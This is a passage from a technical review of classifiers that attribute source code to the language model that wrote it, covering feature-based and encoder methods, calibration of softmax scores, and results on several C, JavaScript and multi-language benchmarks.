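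Guo and colleagues suggest that an easy problem often has one standard solution that every model gives. For example, a function that checks whether a number is even leaves little to choose except a name or two. A harder problem may allow several algorithms, each with its own intermediate variables and helper functions, so models have more ways to differ.

This explanation is plausible, but program length could produce the same result. Longer programs give a classifier more names and statements to use, even if each choice is no more distinctive. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on text rose as the classifier read more of each answer and levelled off after about 256 tokens. Guo and colleagues did not compare easy and hard solutions of equal length, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

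They also describe a positive correlation between difficulty and accuracy, which slightly overstates the result. Nearly all of the improvement is between easy and medium problems. From medium to hard, the score was almost unchanged in two categories and fell in the other four. Only 228 test problems are spread over 18 combinations of category and difficulty, so a few unusual problems could account for differences of a point or two.

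### How stable one model's style is

Even when two models' code differs on average, each model's style may vary too much from one answer to the next for a classifier to tell them apart. In *Attributing ChatGPT-generated Source Codes*, Choi and Mohaisen examined how consistent the style of GPT-3.5 is, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in May 2023. They collected ChatGPT's C++ solutions to eight Google Code Jam problems from each of 2017, 2018 and 2019, with 500 solutions per problem for 2017 and 200 per problem for the other two years.

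To compare the solutions, they trained a classifier for each year on code from 204 human contestants. The classifier then assigned every ChatGPT program to the contestant whose style it most resembled. ChatGPT's solutions to a single problem went to as many as 27 contestants for the 2017 problems, 43 for 2018 and 15 for 2019. If ChatGPT wrote in a single style, nearly all of its solutions to a problem should have gone to the same contestant.

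A few of these styles accounted for much of the code. On one 2017 problem, the classifier used 15 labels but gave one of them to 244 of the 500 programs. The last 100 solutions to each 2017 problem added no new labels, while the number of labels for 2018 was still rising when the data ended at 200 solutions.

The counts of 27 and 43 probably overstate how many styles ChatGPT had. A closed-set classifier must assign every program to someone on its list, so small changes in a program could change its label. The classifier was also only 80.5% to 90.4% accurate on the human contestants. Several hundred solutions to the same problem by one person might also have received many labels, but contest data contain no such set for comparison.

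Still, some of the variation was real. One problem asks for the largest number, up to a given limit, whose digits never decrease from left to right. ChatGPT's first solution treated the number as text and corrected its digits, all within the main function. Its second used two helper functions and counted down from the limit until it found a number that worked. The two programs differ in algorithm, structure and naming, although the same model wrote both from the same prompt.

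Such variation makes a model's style hard to learn from a handful of programs. Choi and Mohaisen built sets of ChatGPT solutions with one program per problem, treated each set as another author alongside 204 people, and tested the classifier on a problem left out of its training. Even when they counted a match to any ChatGPT set as correct, it recognised ChatGPT's code 29.2% of the time for 2017, never for 2018 and 75% of the time for 2019. A simpler classifier that only separated ChatGPT's code from people's, with 6,000 programs for training and testing, reached 87%. The tasks are different, so sample size can't explain the whole improvement, but thousands of examples are much more likely to cover all of a model's common styles.

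GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be more or less consistent. The JavaScript comparison suggests that the difference in consistency depends on the trait. Pairs of GPT-5 programs had less similar word sequences than pairs of GPT-4o programs, but the median similarity in syntax was 0.60 for both.

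## How a classifier turns code into a model name

An attribution classifier turns a program into a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into one score per candidate model. Designs differ mainly in where the numbers come from. Researchers can decide in advance what to count, or let a neural network learn which numbers are useful. The short C function below, invented for illustration, serves as a sample program.

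```c
// Return the largest value in the array
int find_max(int values[], int count) {
    int largest = values[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < count; i++) {
        if (values[i] > largest) {
            largest = values[i];
        }
    }
    return largest;
}
```

### Counted features and boosted trees

Bisztray and colleagues measured each program in their C dataset with Joern, a tool that analyzes the structure of source code. The function above has ten lines, two parameters, two local variables and one return statement. Its statements nest two levels deep, because the `if` is inside the `for`. Its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decision points plus one, is 3.

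Other features describe the syntax tree. If 5 of a function's 50 tree nodes are assignments, the frequency of assignments is 0.1. The team also recorded how often one type of node sits directly above another. The Halstead metrics are calculated from the program as a string of symbols. A function with 30 symbols of 16 different kinds has a Halstead volume of 30 × log2(16), or 120.

Token frequencies tell the classifier which words a program uses. In their JavaScript study, Tihanyi and Cherif counted up to 400 different tokens and gave less weight to those that appear in most programs. Such counts can show a preference for a word like `largest`, but not where in the program it appears. In C, vocabulary probably accounts for most of the classifier's accuracy, since the structural measures barely changed accuracy when Bisztray and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.1.

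XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees, turns these numbers into scores. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 5% of the lines are comments. The answers lead to a number, which XGBoost adds to one candidate's score. XGBoost normally grows one tree per candidate in each round, and it fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Bisztray and colleagues ran 400 rounds with trees up to nine questions deep, so five candidates would need 2,000 trees.

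Combining trees makes a large difference. On the five-model C test, a single decision tree reached 58.9% accuracy and XGBoost reached 90.8%.

Still, adding more trees can't help a classifier detect a habit that its features don't record. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) used only about ten features, including length, comment density, the number of imports and the share of blank lines. The programs solved security-related tasks such as password hashing. A random forest, which combines many separately grown trees, identified the correct model out of seven 48% of the time. Always choosing the most common model would have been correct 17% of the time. The forest confused models from the same family more often than models from different families.

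That is well above chance but far below the results on C. The short feature list may explain the gap, but the smaller dataset may too. Most of the seven models had about 60 samples each, while the C study had about 3,200 training programs per model.

### CodeT5-Authorship

Bisztray and colleagues built their main classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, from CodeT5+, a 770-million-parameter model with an encoder and a decoder. They kept the encoder's 24 layers and removed the decoder, which produces written output that attribution doesn't need.

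The classifier first splits the sample into tokens. A name such as `find_max` may become several tokens, while a common word such as `return` may be just one. The classifier keeps only the first 512 tokens, so it ignores the end of a long program. The sample function fits easily.

The encoder then assigns each token a vector. At first, the vector for `largest` is the same in every program. Each layer updates it with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to those the encoder has learned to treat as relevant. By the last layer, the vector can reflect that this variable starts as the first array element and that the function returns it.

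The classifier passes on only the first token's vector, so the final answer depends on it alone. Training therefore pushes the encoder to collect evidence from the whole program in that vector, although the first token isn't especially informative in itself.

Two linear layers turn that vector into scores. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds them up. The first produces a shorter vector, and the second produces one score per candidate. A function called GELU sits between them. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without it, the two layers could do no more than a single linear layer. During training, a dropout step sets a random 20% of the numbers to zero so that the classifier doesn't depend on just a few of them.

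These last layers are tiny compared with the encoder, but their design affects accuracy. When Tihanyi and Cherif replaced GELU with a different function and added a second dropout step at the start, accuracy rose from 72% to 79.94% in one of their twenty-model tests.

### From scores to probabilities

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z_k is the score for model k and there are K candidates, its probability is

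p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The penalty that training minimizes, known as the cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probability of the true source, y:

L = −log p_y

Suppose a classifier with three candidate models gives scores of 2.1, 1.2 and −0.3 to the sample function. The exponentials of these scores add up to 12.23, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the probability for each model.

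| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, z | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| exp(z) | 8.17 | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Loss if this model is the true source | 0.40 | 1.30 | 2.80 |

The classifier names A. If B wrote the function, the loss is 1.30, and training has to reduce it. The derivative of the loss with respect to a model's score is that model's probability if the model is wrong, and its probability minus 1 if it is the true one. Here, the derivatives are 0.67 for A, −0.73 for B and 0.06 for C.

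Subtracting these rates from the scores gives 1.43, 1.93 and −0.36. The probabilities become 36%, 58% and 6%, so the classifier would now name B. Real training instead adjusts the weights that produce the scores, taking much smaller steps over thousands of programs.

Only the differences between scores affect the result, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities the same. A probability of 67% for A therefore means that A fits better than B and C according to this classifier. It doesn't measure how well A fits on its own.

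### Results on C code

The five-model test used programs by DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two-model test used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Bisztray and colleagues trained several other encoders for comparison, and the ratios in the last column come from their training times. All these results are for code with comments, which raise accuracy.

| Classifier | Five models | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 | Training time, five models | Time relative to XGBoost |
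|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-Authorship | 95.40% | 97.56% | 185 min 55 s | 196 |
| Longformer | 95.00% | 96.19% | 604 min 42 s | 637 |
| DeBERTa-V3, 512 tokens | 94.25% | 96.31% | 107 min 2 s | 113 |
| CodeBERT | 93.52% | 95.31% | 80 min 40 s | 85 |
| BERT | 92.65% | 94.75% | 85 min 5 s | 90 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 91.87% | 96.88% | 454 min 43 s | 479 |
| XGBoost | 90.80% | 92.2% | 57 s | 1 |

The five-model test set had 4,000 programs, 800 from each model. CodeT5-Authorship got 184 wrong and XGBoost got 368 wrong, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. CodeT5-Authorship beat Longformer by only 16 programs, which could easily be chance, especially as the team tried several versions of CodeT5-Authorship on the same data.

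CodeT5-Authorship missed 77 of the 800 DeepSeek programs, which account for 42% of all its errors. Its average recall on the other four models was 96.7%, so the overall accuracy of 95.40% is too high an estimate for DeepSeek and slightly too low for the rest.

In the two-model test, the best classifier gave 1,561 correct answers out of 1,600 (97.56%), only nine more than the next best, a version of DeBERTa-V3 with a 2,048-token limit. Accuracy was higher than in the five-model test, but random guessing would also be right 50% of the time instead of 20%.

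Allowing longer inputs made little difference. On the five-model test, DeBERTa-V3 scored 94.25% with 512 tokens, 94.02% with 1,024 and 94.15% with 2,048. Either the start of a C program contains most of the useful evidence, or this encoder makes poor use of the rest. Bisztray and colleagues point out that DeBERTa-V3 was designed mainly for 512 tokens, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

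They also conclude that a network's size is not the deciding factor, because Qwen2-1.5B did worse than the much smaller BERT in the five-model test. But they trained Qwen2-1.5B with a method that saves compute by updating only about 1% of its weights, which may have hurt its performance. Qwen2-1.5B also did better than BERT in the two-model test.

Bisztray and colleagues found that XGBoost came within 4.6 points of their best classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, which took 196 times as long to train. They write that XGBoost needed about 600 times less training time, but that ratio fits Longformer, which took 637 times as long as XGBoost.

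Both ratios depend on the test setup as well as the designs. In a JavaScript test with five OpenAI models, Tihanyi and Cherif trained a revised CodeT5 classifier in 28 minutes and 15 seconds and XGBoost in 49 seconds, a ratio of about 35. They stored numbers with less precision, which in their twenty-model test cut training from 958 minutes to 111 and lowered accuracy by 1–3%. They also used fewer programs than the C study.

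For C, Bisztray and colleagues found that about 2,000 programs per model gave similar accuracy to 4,000, so more data would probably not have helped much.

Choudhury and colleagues report reaching a higher score on the same C dataset, 98.92%, by also giving the classifier an image of each program. They compile the code and turn every three bytes of the result into the colour of one pixel. An image network converts the image into a vector, which the classifier combines with a vector from a code encoder. The best image network alone reached 71.50%. Compiling removes comments and layout, so this score suggests that models also differ in other traits, although a compiled C file still contains printed messages and function names.

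The 98.92% is not a clear improvement on 95.40%. Choudhury and colleagues describe a test with eight models instead of five, and their macro-F1 of 93.82% is again too low to fit the accuracy. They also report the same accuracy for CodeBERT, 93.52%, that Bisztray and colleagues report for five models, which would be a surprising coincidence if the tests differed.

### DCAN: subtracting the task

Two programs that sort a list have a lot in common, whichever models wrote them. Guo and colleagues argue that an encoder's vector mostly describes the task, which can hide the weaker signs of the source model. Their Disentangled Code Attribution Network (DCAN) tries to remove the task information from the vector before classifying it.

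DCAN starts with UniXcoder, an encoder trained on code. As in CodeT5-Authorship, the input limit is 512 tokens and the first token's vector represents the whole program. This vector has 768 numbers and is called h_base. A small network then estimates h_com, the part that all answers to the same task should share. DCAN subtracts one from the other:

h_spec = h_base − h_com

A single linear layer and a softmax turn h_spec into probabilities. DCAN estimates h_com from the program's own vector, so it doesn't need other models' answers to the task at this point.

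Suppose a vector has only two numbers, one for the task and one for the model's style. Claude's answer to a sorting task might be (5, 2) and ChatGPT's (5, −2), with a shared part of (5, 0). Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 2) for Claude and (0, −2) for ChatGPT. If Claude's answer to a different task is (−3, 2) and the shared part is (−3, 0), the remainder is again (0, 2).

Nobody tells the network what the shared part is, so it has to learn it. The training loss has two parts:

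L_total = L_cls + λ L_rc, with λ = 0.2

The first part, L_cls, is the average cross-entropy of the probabilities computed from h_spec. It rewards DCAN for naming the right model. The second part, L_rc, compares answers to the same task. For programs i and q, it is

1 − cos(h_com of i, h_com of q)

averaged over all such pairs in a training batch. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This part therefore rewards DCAN for giving all answers to a task the same shared part. The factor λ makes it count one-fifth as much as the first.

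Guo and colleagues took two detectors built to separate human code from AI code, adapted them to choose between four models, and compared them with DCAN. The accuracies below are for code without comments.

| Classifier | C | Go | Java | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPTSensor | 82.46% | 82.13% | 76.43% | 66.52% | 76.89% |
| GPTSniffer | 92.17% | 94.21% | 91.04% | 79.27% | 89.17% |
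| DCAN | 96.16% | 96.28% | 93.17% | 85.28% | 92.72% |

DCAN is the most accurate in every language, and its lead over GPTSniffer ranges from 2.1 points on Go and Java to 6.0 on Python. But GPTSniffer uses CodeBERT and DCAN uses a different encoder, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the lead comes from subtraction.

### How much the subtraction adds

Guo and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes. On Java without comments, accuracy was 92.65% with h_base and 93.17% with h_spec, so the subtraction added 0.52 percentage points.

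The Java test set has 912 programs, four for each of 228 tasks, so the gain is about five programs. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and Guo and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Even without subtraction, the classifier was 1.61 points more accurate than GPTSniffer, so about three-quarters of DCAN's lead on Java came from something other than subtraction, most likely the encoder or its training.

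A small gain is to be expected from this dataset. All four models answered the same tasks, so ordinary training does little to make the classifier use the task. In the two-number example, a linear layer can separate Claude from ChatGPT without subtraction by giving the first number a weight of zero.

The second part of the loss also has a loophole. It rewards h_com for being the same across answers to one task but doesn't require it to differ between tasks, so the network could minimize this part by producing the same h_com for every program. Subtracting that constant vector would only shift the scores by fixed amounts, which the final linear layer can undo.

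The chance-level accuracy with h_com alone doesn't rule this out, because a constant vector would give the same result. A better test would be whether the task can be identified from h_com, but the paper doesn't report that test.

The second part of the loss compares answers to the same task, so it depends on how training batches are formed. The Java training data without comments has about 10,560 programs, four per task, and each batch has 32. If DCAN's batches were random, only about 13% would contain even one pair of answers to the same task, and the second part of the loss could not be used on the rest. Guo and colleagues may have deliberately grouped answers to the same task, but they do not describe doing so.

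DCAN also needed little data. With 10% of the Java training set, or about 264 programs per model, its F1 was 88.03%, compared with 61.62% for CodeGPTSensor. Guo and colleagues credit the subtraction, but they don't report how the same encoder, UniXcoder, performs without it when trained on that little data. UniXcoder's earlier training on a large amount of code could explain much of the advantage.

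Subtraction may help more on Python, where DCAN's lead is largest, or when candidate models have answered different tasks, but the ablation covers neither case. Setting λ to zero would also be a useful test, because the small network adds layers to the classifier, which could improve accuracy even without the second part of the loss.

### Why a softmax score is not a chance of being right

Softmax produces numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. But nothing in the formula guarantees that a classifier will be right 90% of the time when its top score is 0.9. A classifier with this property is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

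P(the answer is correct, given a confidence of p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Out of 100 attributions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct.

Training can push a network away from this. In the three-model example, tripling every score leaves A in first place but raises its probability from 67% to 94%. If A is the true source, the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.07. Once a network labels nearly all its training programs correctly, it can keep reducing the loss just by becoming more confident. The network is then also more confident on new programs, where it makes more mistakes.

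Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers. A 110-layer network was more accurate than an older five-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of the problem. Researchers group attributions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. For example, if a classifier makes 600 attributions with 98% average confidence and 95% accuracy, and 400 with 75% average confidence and 65% accuracy, its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.8 percentage points.

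The main papers on C, JavaScript and DCAN report no such measure, so the 99% and 100% confidence in Bisztray and colleagues' cross-check can't replace their classifier's accuracy on new programs.

These scores can be misleading, as a related task shows. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) trained a detector to separate human code from AI code. Its macro-F1 was 0.48 when it labelled everything scoring above 0.5 as AI, and rose to 0.70 when they raised the threshold to 1.0. Many human programs must have scored above 0.5, so a score of, say, 0.9 was weak evidence that AI wrote the code.

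### What calibration would require

The usual remedy is to adjust the scores after training. Temperature scaling, the main point of comparison in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), divides every score by a positive number T before the softmax. With T = 2, A's probability in the example falls from 67% to 52%. The classifier still names the same model, because dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Researchers choose T using labelled samples held out from training.

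Temperature scaling may work less well for code. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested several adjustments on seven code models trained to find software defects and security flaws. Temperature scaling raised CodeBERT's calibration error from 14.6% to 20.3% on security flaws and from 9.7% to 11.4% on defects. This is weak evidence about the standard method, though, because they divided the final confidence by T instead of the scores that go into the softmax. Two more flexible adjustments usually reduced the error sharply: one fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to the share of correct answers, and the other fits a rising series of steps.

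Even a well-calibrated classifier can make confident mistakes. Rathnasuriya and Yang point out that adjusting the scores doesn't change how the answers rank, as long as a higher original score always gets a higher adjusted score. An investigator who accepts only the 100 most confident attributions will therefore accept the same 100 before and after the adjustment, including the same errors. The adjustment gives a better estimate of how many are wrong, but doesn't help identify which ones.

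Calibration samples must also resemble the code the classifier will be used on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* assumes that they come from the same source as the test data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, even after temperature scaling, calibration error tended to grow in every image classifier it covers as the data became less like the training data. Calibrating a classifier for repository code would therefore require repository samples whose source models are known, and such samples are scarce.

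The most likely source also depends on how much of the code each model writes. Suppose that the probabilities of 67%, 27% and 6% are well calibrated for data with equal numbers of programs from A, B and C. They need adjusting for a company where B writes 80% of the AI-generated code and A and C write 10% each. Multiplying each probability by that model's share and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 23% for A, 75% for B and 2% for C, so B is now the most likely source.

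A classifier can also return a set of possible sources when the evidence is weak. One method, conformal prediction, uses held-out samples to choose a cutoff such that the probability the classifier gives the true source meets it in, say, 90% of cases. For a new program, the method lists every model whose probability meets the cutoff. If the cutoff were 0.2, it would list both A and B for the original example, which an investigator could treat as no answer.

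*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) applies this method to AI-generated text. The 90% guarantee depends on new samples resembling the held-out ones. When they differ, the method can still return a single model that is wrong.

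## How the number and similarity of candidate models change the score

The best results for C and JavaScript come from tests with two to five candidate models. Adding candidates should lower the score because the classifier has more wrong answers to choose from, and using closely related candidates should lower it because the wrong answers are harder to rule out. It is less clear that these two changes can account for the full gap between about 95% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.328, the best attribution result that Orel and colleagues report on AICD Bench, their benchmark of 77 models.

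### Longer lists and closer relatives

Tihanyi and Cherif began with five models from different developers: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A classifier based on BERT identified the correct model for 97.9% of the test programs. When all five candidates were OpenAI models, the same kind of classifier was correct for 90.2%. Each test set had 2,500 programs, so the number of errors rose from about 50 to 244. Most of the errors among the OpenAI models were between closely related models, such as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, or different versions of GPT-5.

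They then tried ten candidate models and finally all twenty in their dataset, which come from eight families. CodeT5-JSA, in the table below, is their revision of the CodeT5 classifier from the C study.

| Classifier | Five OpenAI models | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-JSA | 95.76% | 93.60% | 85.95% |
| Longformer | 94.28% | 93.62% | 86.79% |
| CodeBERT | 94.28% | 91.88% | 85.87% |
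| BERT | 90.24% | 89.56% | 81.99% |
| XGBoost | 88.72% | 86.60% | 75.78% |
| Linear SVM | 82.64% | 76.44% | 58.97% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Random guessing is right less often when there are more candidate models, so the same accuracy is a better result on a longer list. One way to adjust for this is to measure how far a classifier gets from guessing towards a perfect score, which is (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) for K models. CodeT5-JSA gets 94.7% of the way with five models, 92.9% with ten and 85.2% with twenty, a modest loss for a list four times as long. The linear SVM, which can only add up weighted word counts, loses far more.

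The JavaScript paper's abstract reports accuracies for CodeT5-JSA of 94.6% on ten models and 88.5% on twenty, which are 1.0 and 2.6 points higher than those in the paper's table. Reduced numerical precision probably explains the gap. It lowers accuracy by 1–3%, and the training time that Tihanyi and Cherif list beside the 85.95% is the 111 minutes of the reduced-precision run. But they never give this explanation, and their conclusion cites the table for the higher figures, which the table doesn't contain. If the explanation is right, the abstract's claim that CodeT5-JSA beats Longformer compares CodeT5-JSA at full precision with Longformer at reduced precision. At the same precision, Longformer was slightly ahead on twenty models.

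The BERT results suggest that the similarity of the candidate models matters at least as much as their number. Replacing five unrelated models with five related ones lowered the score by 7.7 percentage points. The score for the mixed list of ten was only 0.7 points lower than for the five OpenAI models.

A rough calculation helps separate the effect of the number of candidates from that of their similarity. Suppose each wrong candidate has the same small chance, q, of outscoring the true source, independently of the others. With K candidates, accuracy is then (1 − q)^(K − 1). BERT's 97.9% accuracy on five unrelated models implies a q of about 0.5%, which would give 90% on twenty equally unrelated models. Its 90.2% on the OpenAI models implies a q of about 2.5%, which would give 61% on twenty models that closely related. The actual accuracy on twenty models is 82.0%, between these two figures,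 as expected if most of them have a few close relatives and many distant ones. The calculation is only approximate because real candidates aren't independent. A proper test would compare lists of different lengths with one model per family, which this dataset would allow for up to eight models.

### Sorting 77 models into families

In AICD Bench, a classifier must attribute code in nine programming languages to one of 11 model families or to a human. ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder, did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.328. Random guessing scored 0.057, and always answering "human" scored 0.054.

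Other things being equal, it should be easier to attribute code to a model family than to an individual model. Any classifier that names individual models can also name families, since the answer "GPT-4o-mini" can be read as "OpenAI". Every correct answer stays correct, and confusing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini no longer counts as an error. So using family labels can't by itself explain why the score is so low.

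ModernBERT's confusion matrix shows large differences between families. The table combines it with the number of models Orel and colleagues list for each family.

| True source | Models | Correctly labelled | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 99.6% | several, at 0.1% each |
| OpenAI | 2 | 80.7% | Qwen (9.4%) |
| StarCoder | 6 | 36.5% | human (47.6%) |
| Gemma | 7 | 31.4% | human (15.9%) |
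| Granite | 8 | 26.5% | StarCoder (20.4%) |
| Qwen | 12 | 23.6% | Phi (17.3%) |
| Mistral | 5 | 22.5% | Granite (27.0%) |
| Phi | 7 | 21.6% | OpenAI (21.7%) |
| Yi | 4 | 18.9% | Llama (17.5%) |
| Gemini | 5 | 17.9% | Gemma (about 54%) |
| Llama | 15 | 16.6% | human (19.3%) |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 7.0% | StarCoder (18.4%) |

ModernBERT recognised OpenAI's code four times out of five. For DeepSeek it did slightly worse than a random choice among the 12 labels, which would be right 8.3% of the time. It assigned at least 11% of DeepSeek's programs to each of six other classes. Its average recall across the classes other than human and OpenAI was about 22%.

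Orel and colleagues attribute the two high scores to low variety within each class. The OpenAI class contains only two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and they count people as a single source. This explanation is hard to accept for the human class, because its code comes from many programmers. The large amount of human code more likely explains that class's high score.

The explanation is more plausible for OpenAI, but across the other ten families, the number of models barely correlates with recall (about −0.06). For example, Yi has four models and a recall of 18.9%, while Qwen has twelve and a recall of 23.6%. Differences between the models in a family may matter more than their number. The DeepSeek family combines small coding models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so its models may not share a style that a classifier can learn. In the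 C study, where DeepSeek-V3 was the only DeepSeek model, the best classifier recognised 90.4% of its programs.

Some of the confusions are easy to understand. Google developed both Gemini and Gemma, and the two families probably share some training methods. StarCoder includes several base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They mostly continue code the way people wrote it, which probably explains why ModernBERT labelled nearly half of their output as human. Sun and colleagues similarly found that models writing ordinary text were harder to tell apart before instruction training than after it.

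The score of 0.328 also doesn't show how high a score is possible, because Orel and colleagues wanted to show that the benchmark works and state that they weren't trying to get the best result. They trained six encoders with the same basic settings, using three passes over the data and at most 512 tokens per sample. UniXcoder scored 0.266, CodeBERT 0.237, RoBERTa 0.175 and DeBERTa 0.121. CodeT5+ scored 0.054, the same as always answering "human", although a CodeT5+ encoder produced the best results on C. It is much more likely that training went wrong than that this encoder can't learn to recognise model families.

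Asking a chat model to name the family didn't work either. On a 5% sample of AICD Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.054, or 0.055 when Orel and colleagues added reasoning instructions and a short profile of each family. It may well have called almost everything human, since always answering "human" would also score exactly 0.054. Choudhury and colleagues had more success with newer chat models on the eight-model C dataset, where Gemini 3 Pro was right 66.5% of the time without examples and 83.7% with them. The C dataset has no human class, so a chat model can't fail in the same way there.

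### When most of the samples are human

SemEval-2026 Task 13 used related data, with ten model families instead of eleven. ACL's call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, describes the attribution subtask, Subtask B, as identifying the specific model, but the labels gave only the model's family. The subtask attracted 34 teams, according to the organisers' overview, *SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026).

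About 88.4% of the training samples were human, so a classifier that always answers "human" has an accuracy of 88.4% on data with that mix. For the human class, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.884, so the F1 score is

2 × 0.884 × 1 / (0.884 + 1) = 0.938

For each of the ten model families, the F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.938 / 11, or 0.085.

Chauhan and Nur's unweighted classifier, with its macro-F1 of 0.086, was in almost exactly this position. Weighting each class in inverse proportion to its size raised the score to 0.345, with an error on one of the smallest families counting about 221 times as much as an error on human code. The 0.345 comes from validation data, not the official test set.

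The accompanying fall in accuracy, from 88.4% to 78.7%, comes from human code that the classifier now attributes to a model. The paper instead says that each lost point corresponds to AI code the classifier now attributes correctly, but correct attributions raise accuracy. If c is the percentage of all samples that are AI-generated and correctly attributed, an accuracy of 78.7% means that human code wrongly attributed to a model makes up c + 9.7 percent of all samples. Only 11.6% of the samples are AI-generated, so c can't exceed 11.6, and at most 35% of the samples that the classifier attributed to a model family came from that family. An auditor who used it on similar data would be wrong about most of the files it linked to a model.

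Other teams did better on the official test set. Ispas and Nisioi (2026) describe the seventh-place entry in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, and Skurla and colleagues describe the thirteenth-place entry.

| Team | Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ispas and Nisioi | UniXcoder | 0.422 |
| Ispas and Nisioi | CodeBERT | 0.392 |
| Ispas and Nisioi | CodeT5+ | 0.385 |
| Ispas and Nisioi | Counts of short character sequences | 0.255 |
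| Skurla and colleagues | CodeGemma 7B, all training data | 0.396 |
| Skurla and colleagues | CodeGemma 7B, balanced subset | 0.357 |
| Organisers | CodeBERT | 0.229 |

Six teams scored higher than 0.422, so that score isn't the limit for this dataset. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came fifth with ModernBERT, the encoder that also did best on AICD Bench. It beat encoders made specifically for code. The team found that comments and other ordinary language in the samples helped identify the family, which may be why a general-purpose encoder did well. But even after training, ModernBERT's vectors didn't separate the families clearly.

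Ispas and Nisioi gave UniXcoder several advantages over their other encoders. It could read 1,024 tokens of each sample, while CodeBERT could read 512. They shortened long programs to fit by keeping only the beginning and end. They also trained UniXcoder three times and averaged nine predictions per sample. They did not test these choices separately, so it is unclear which helped.

They used class weights too, and consider them important. Their formula for a class with n training samples is

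w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), with β = 0.9995

For the 442,000 human samples, βⁿ is practically zero and w is 0.0005. For a family with 2,000 samples, βⁿ is about 0.37 and w is about 0.0008. An error on the rarest family therefore counts only 1.6 times as much as an error on human code, compared with 221 times for Chauhan and Nur. CodeBERT still reached 0.392 with these nearly equal weights. So imbalance makes it easy for a model to learn to label everything "human", but training can avoid this without strong weighting. Chauhan and Nur's unweighted CodeBERT probably failed partly because of other details of its training.

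Discarding human samples is a poor way to correct class imbalance. When Skurla and colleagues limited every class to 2,000 samples, the macro-F1 of their larger CodeGemma classifier fell from 0.396 to 0.357, and that of the smaller one fell from 0.365 to 0.312. The limit removed most of the human samples, but also up to four-fifths of the samples from the larger model families. They had already weighted the classes during training, so the imbalance in the full dataset did little harm, and the classifier had more examples to learn from.

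The errors are similar to those on AICD Bench. All four of Ispas and Nisioi's encoders had an F1 of at least 0.80 on human code and on OpenAI's, but at most 0.11 on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had 4,162 training samples, more than Yi, StarCoder or Gemma, so a shortage of examples isn't the main problem. UniXcoder's macro-F1 of 0.422 is the mean of 11 F1 scores. Since the scores for human code and OpenAI are each at least 0.80, the other nine families average at most 0.34. The macro-F1 can therefore overstate how well the classifier recognises a typical family.

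### Six classes and one pair of near-twins

The *CoDet-M4* dataset (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025) has six classes: human code and one class for each of five models (GPT-4o, CodeLlama, Llama 3.1, CodeQwen1.5 and Nxcode). About 52% of the test samples are human, so always answering "human" would give a macro-F1 of 0.11.

The best classifier, built on UniXcoder, had an accuracy of 79.35% and a macro-F1 of 0.663 when it had to name the model as well as recognise human code. On the same dataset, UniXcoder's accuracy was 98.65% when it only had to distinguish human code from AI-generated code. If it recognised human code about as well in both tasks, it must have attributed a little under 60% of the AI-generated samples to the right model, compared with 20% for guessing among five models.

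Most of the confusion was between CodeQwen1.5 and Nxcode. Nxcode is CodeQwen1.5 with additional training, so the two are even more similar than most of the OpenAI models in the JavaScript study are to each other. When there are few candidates, one such pair can lower the score considerably. Suppose a classifier recognises the human class and three of the models perfectly but can only guess between the other two. With equal numbers of samples from all six classes, its accuracy and macro-F1 would both be 83%, compared with 100% if the two models shared one label.

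Besides the similarity of the models, the way Orel and colleagues built CoDET-M4 made attribution harder. They removed all comments, which are one of the best clues to the source model. They also gave different LeetCode and GitHub tasks to different models, so the classifier couldn't always compare how the models had solved the same problem.

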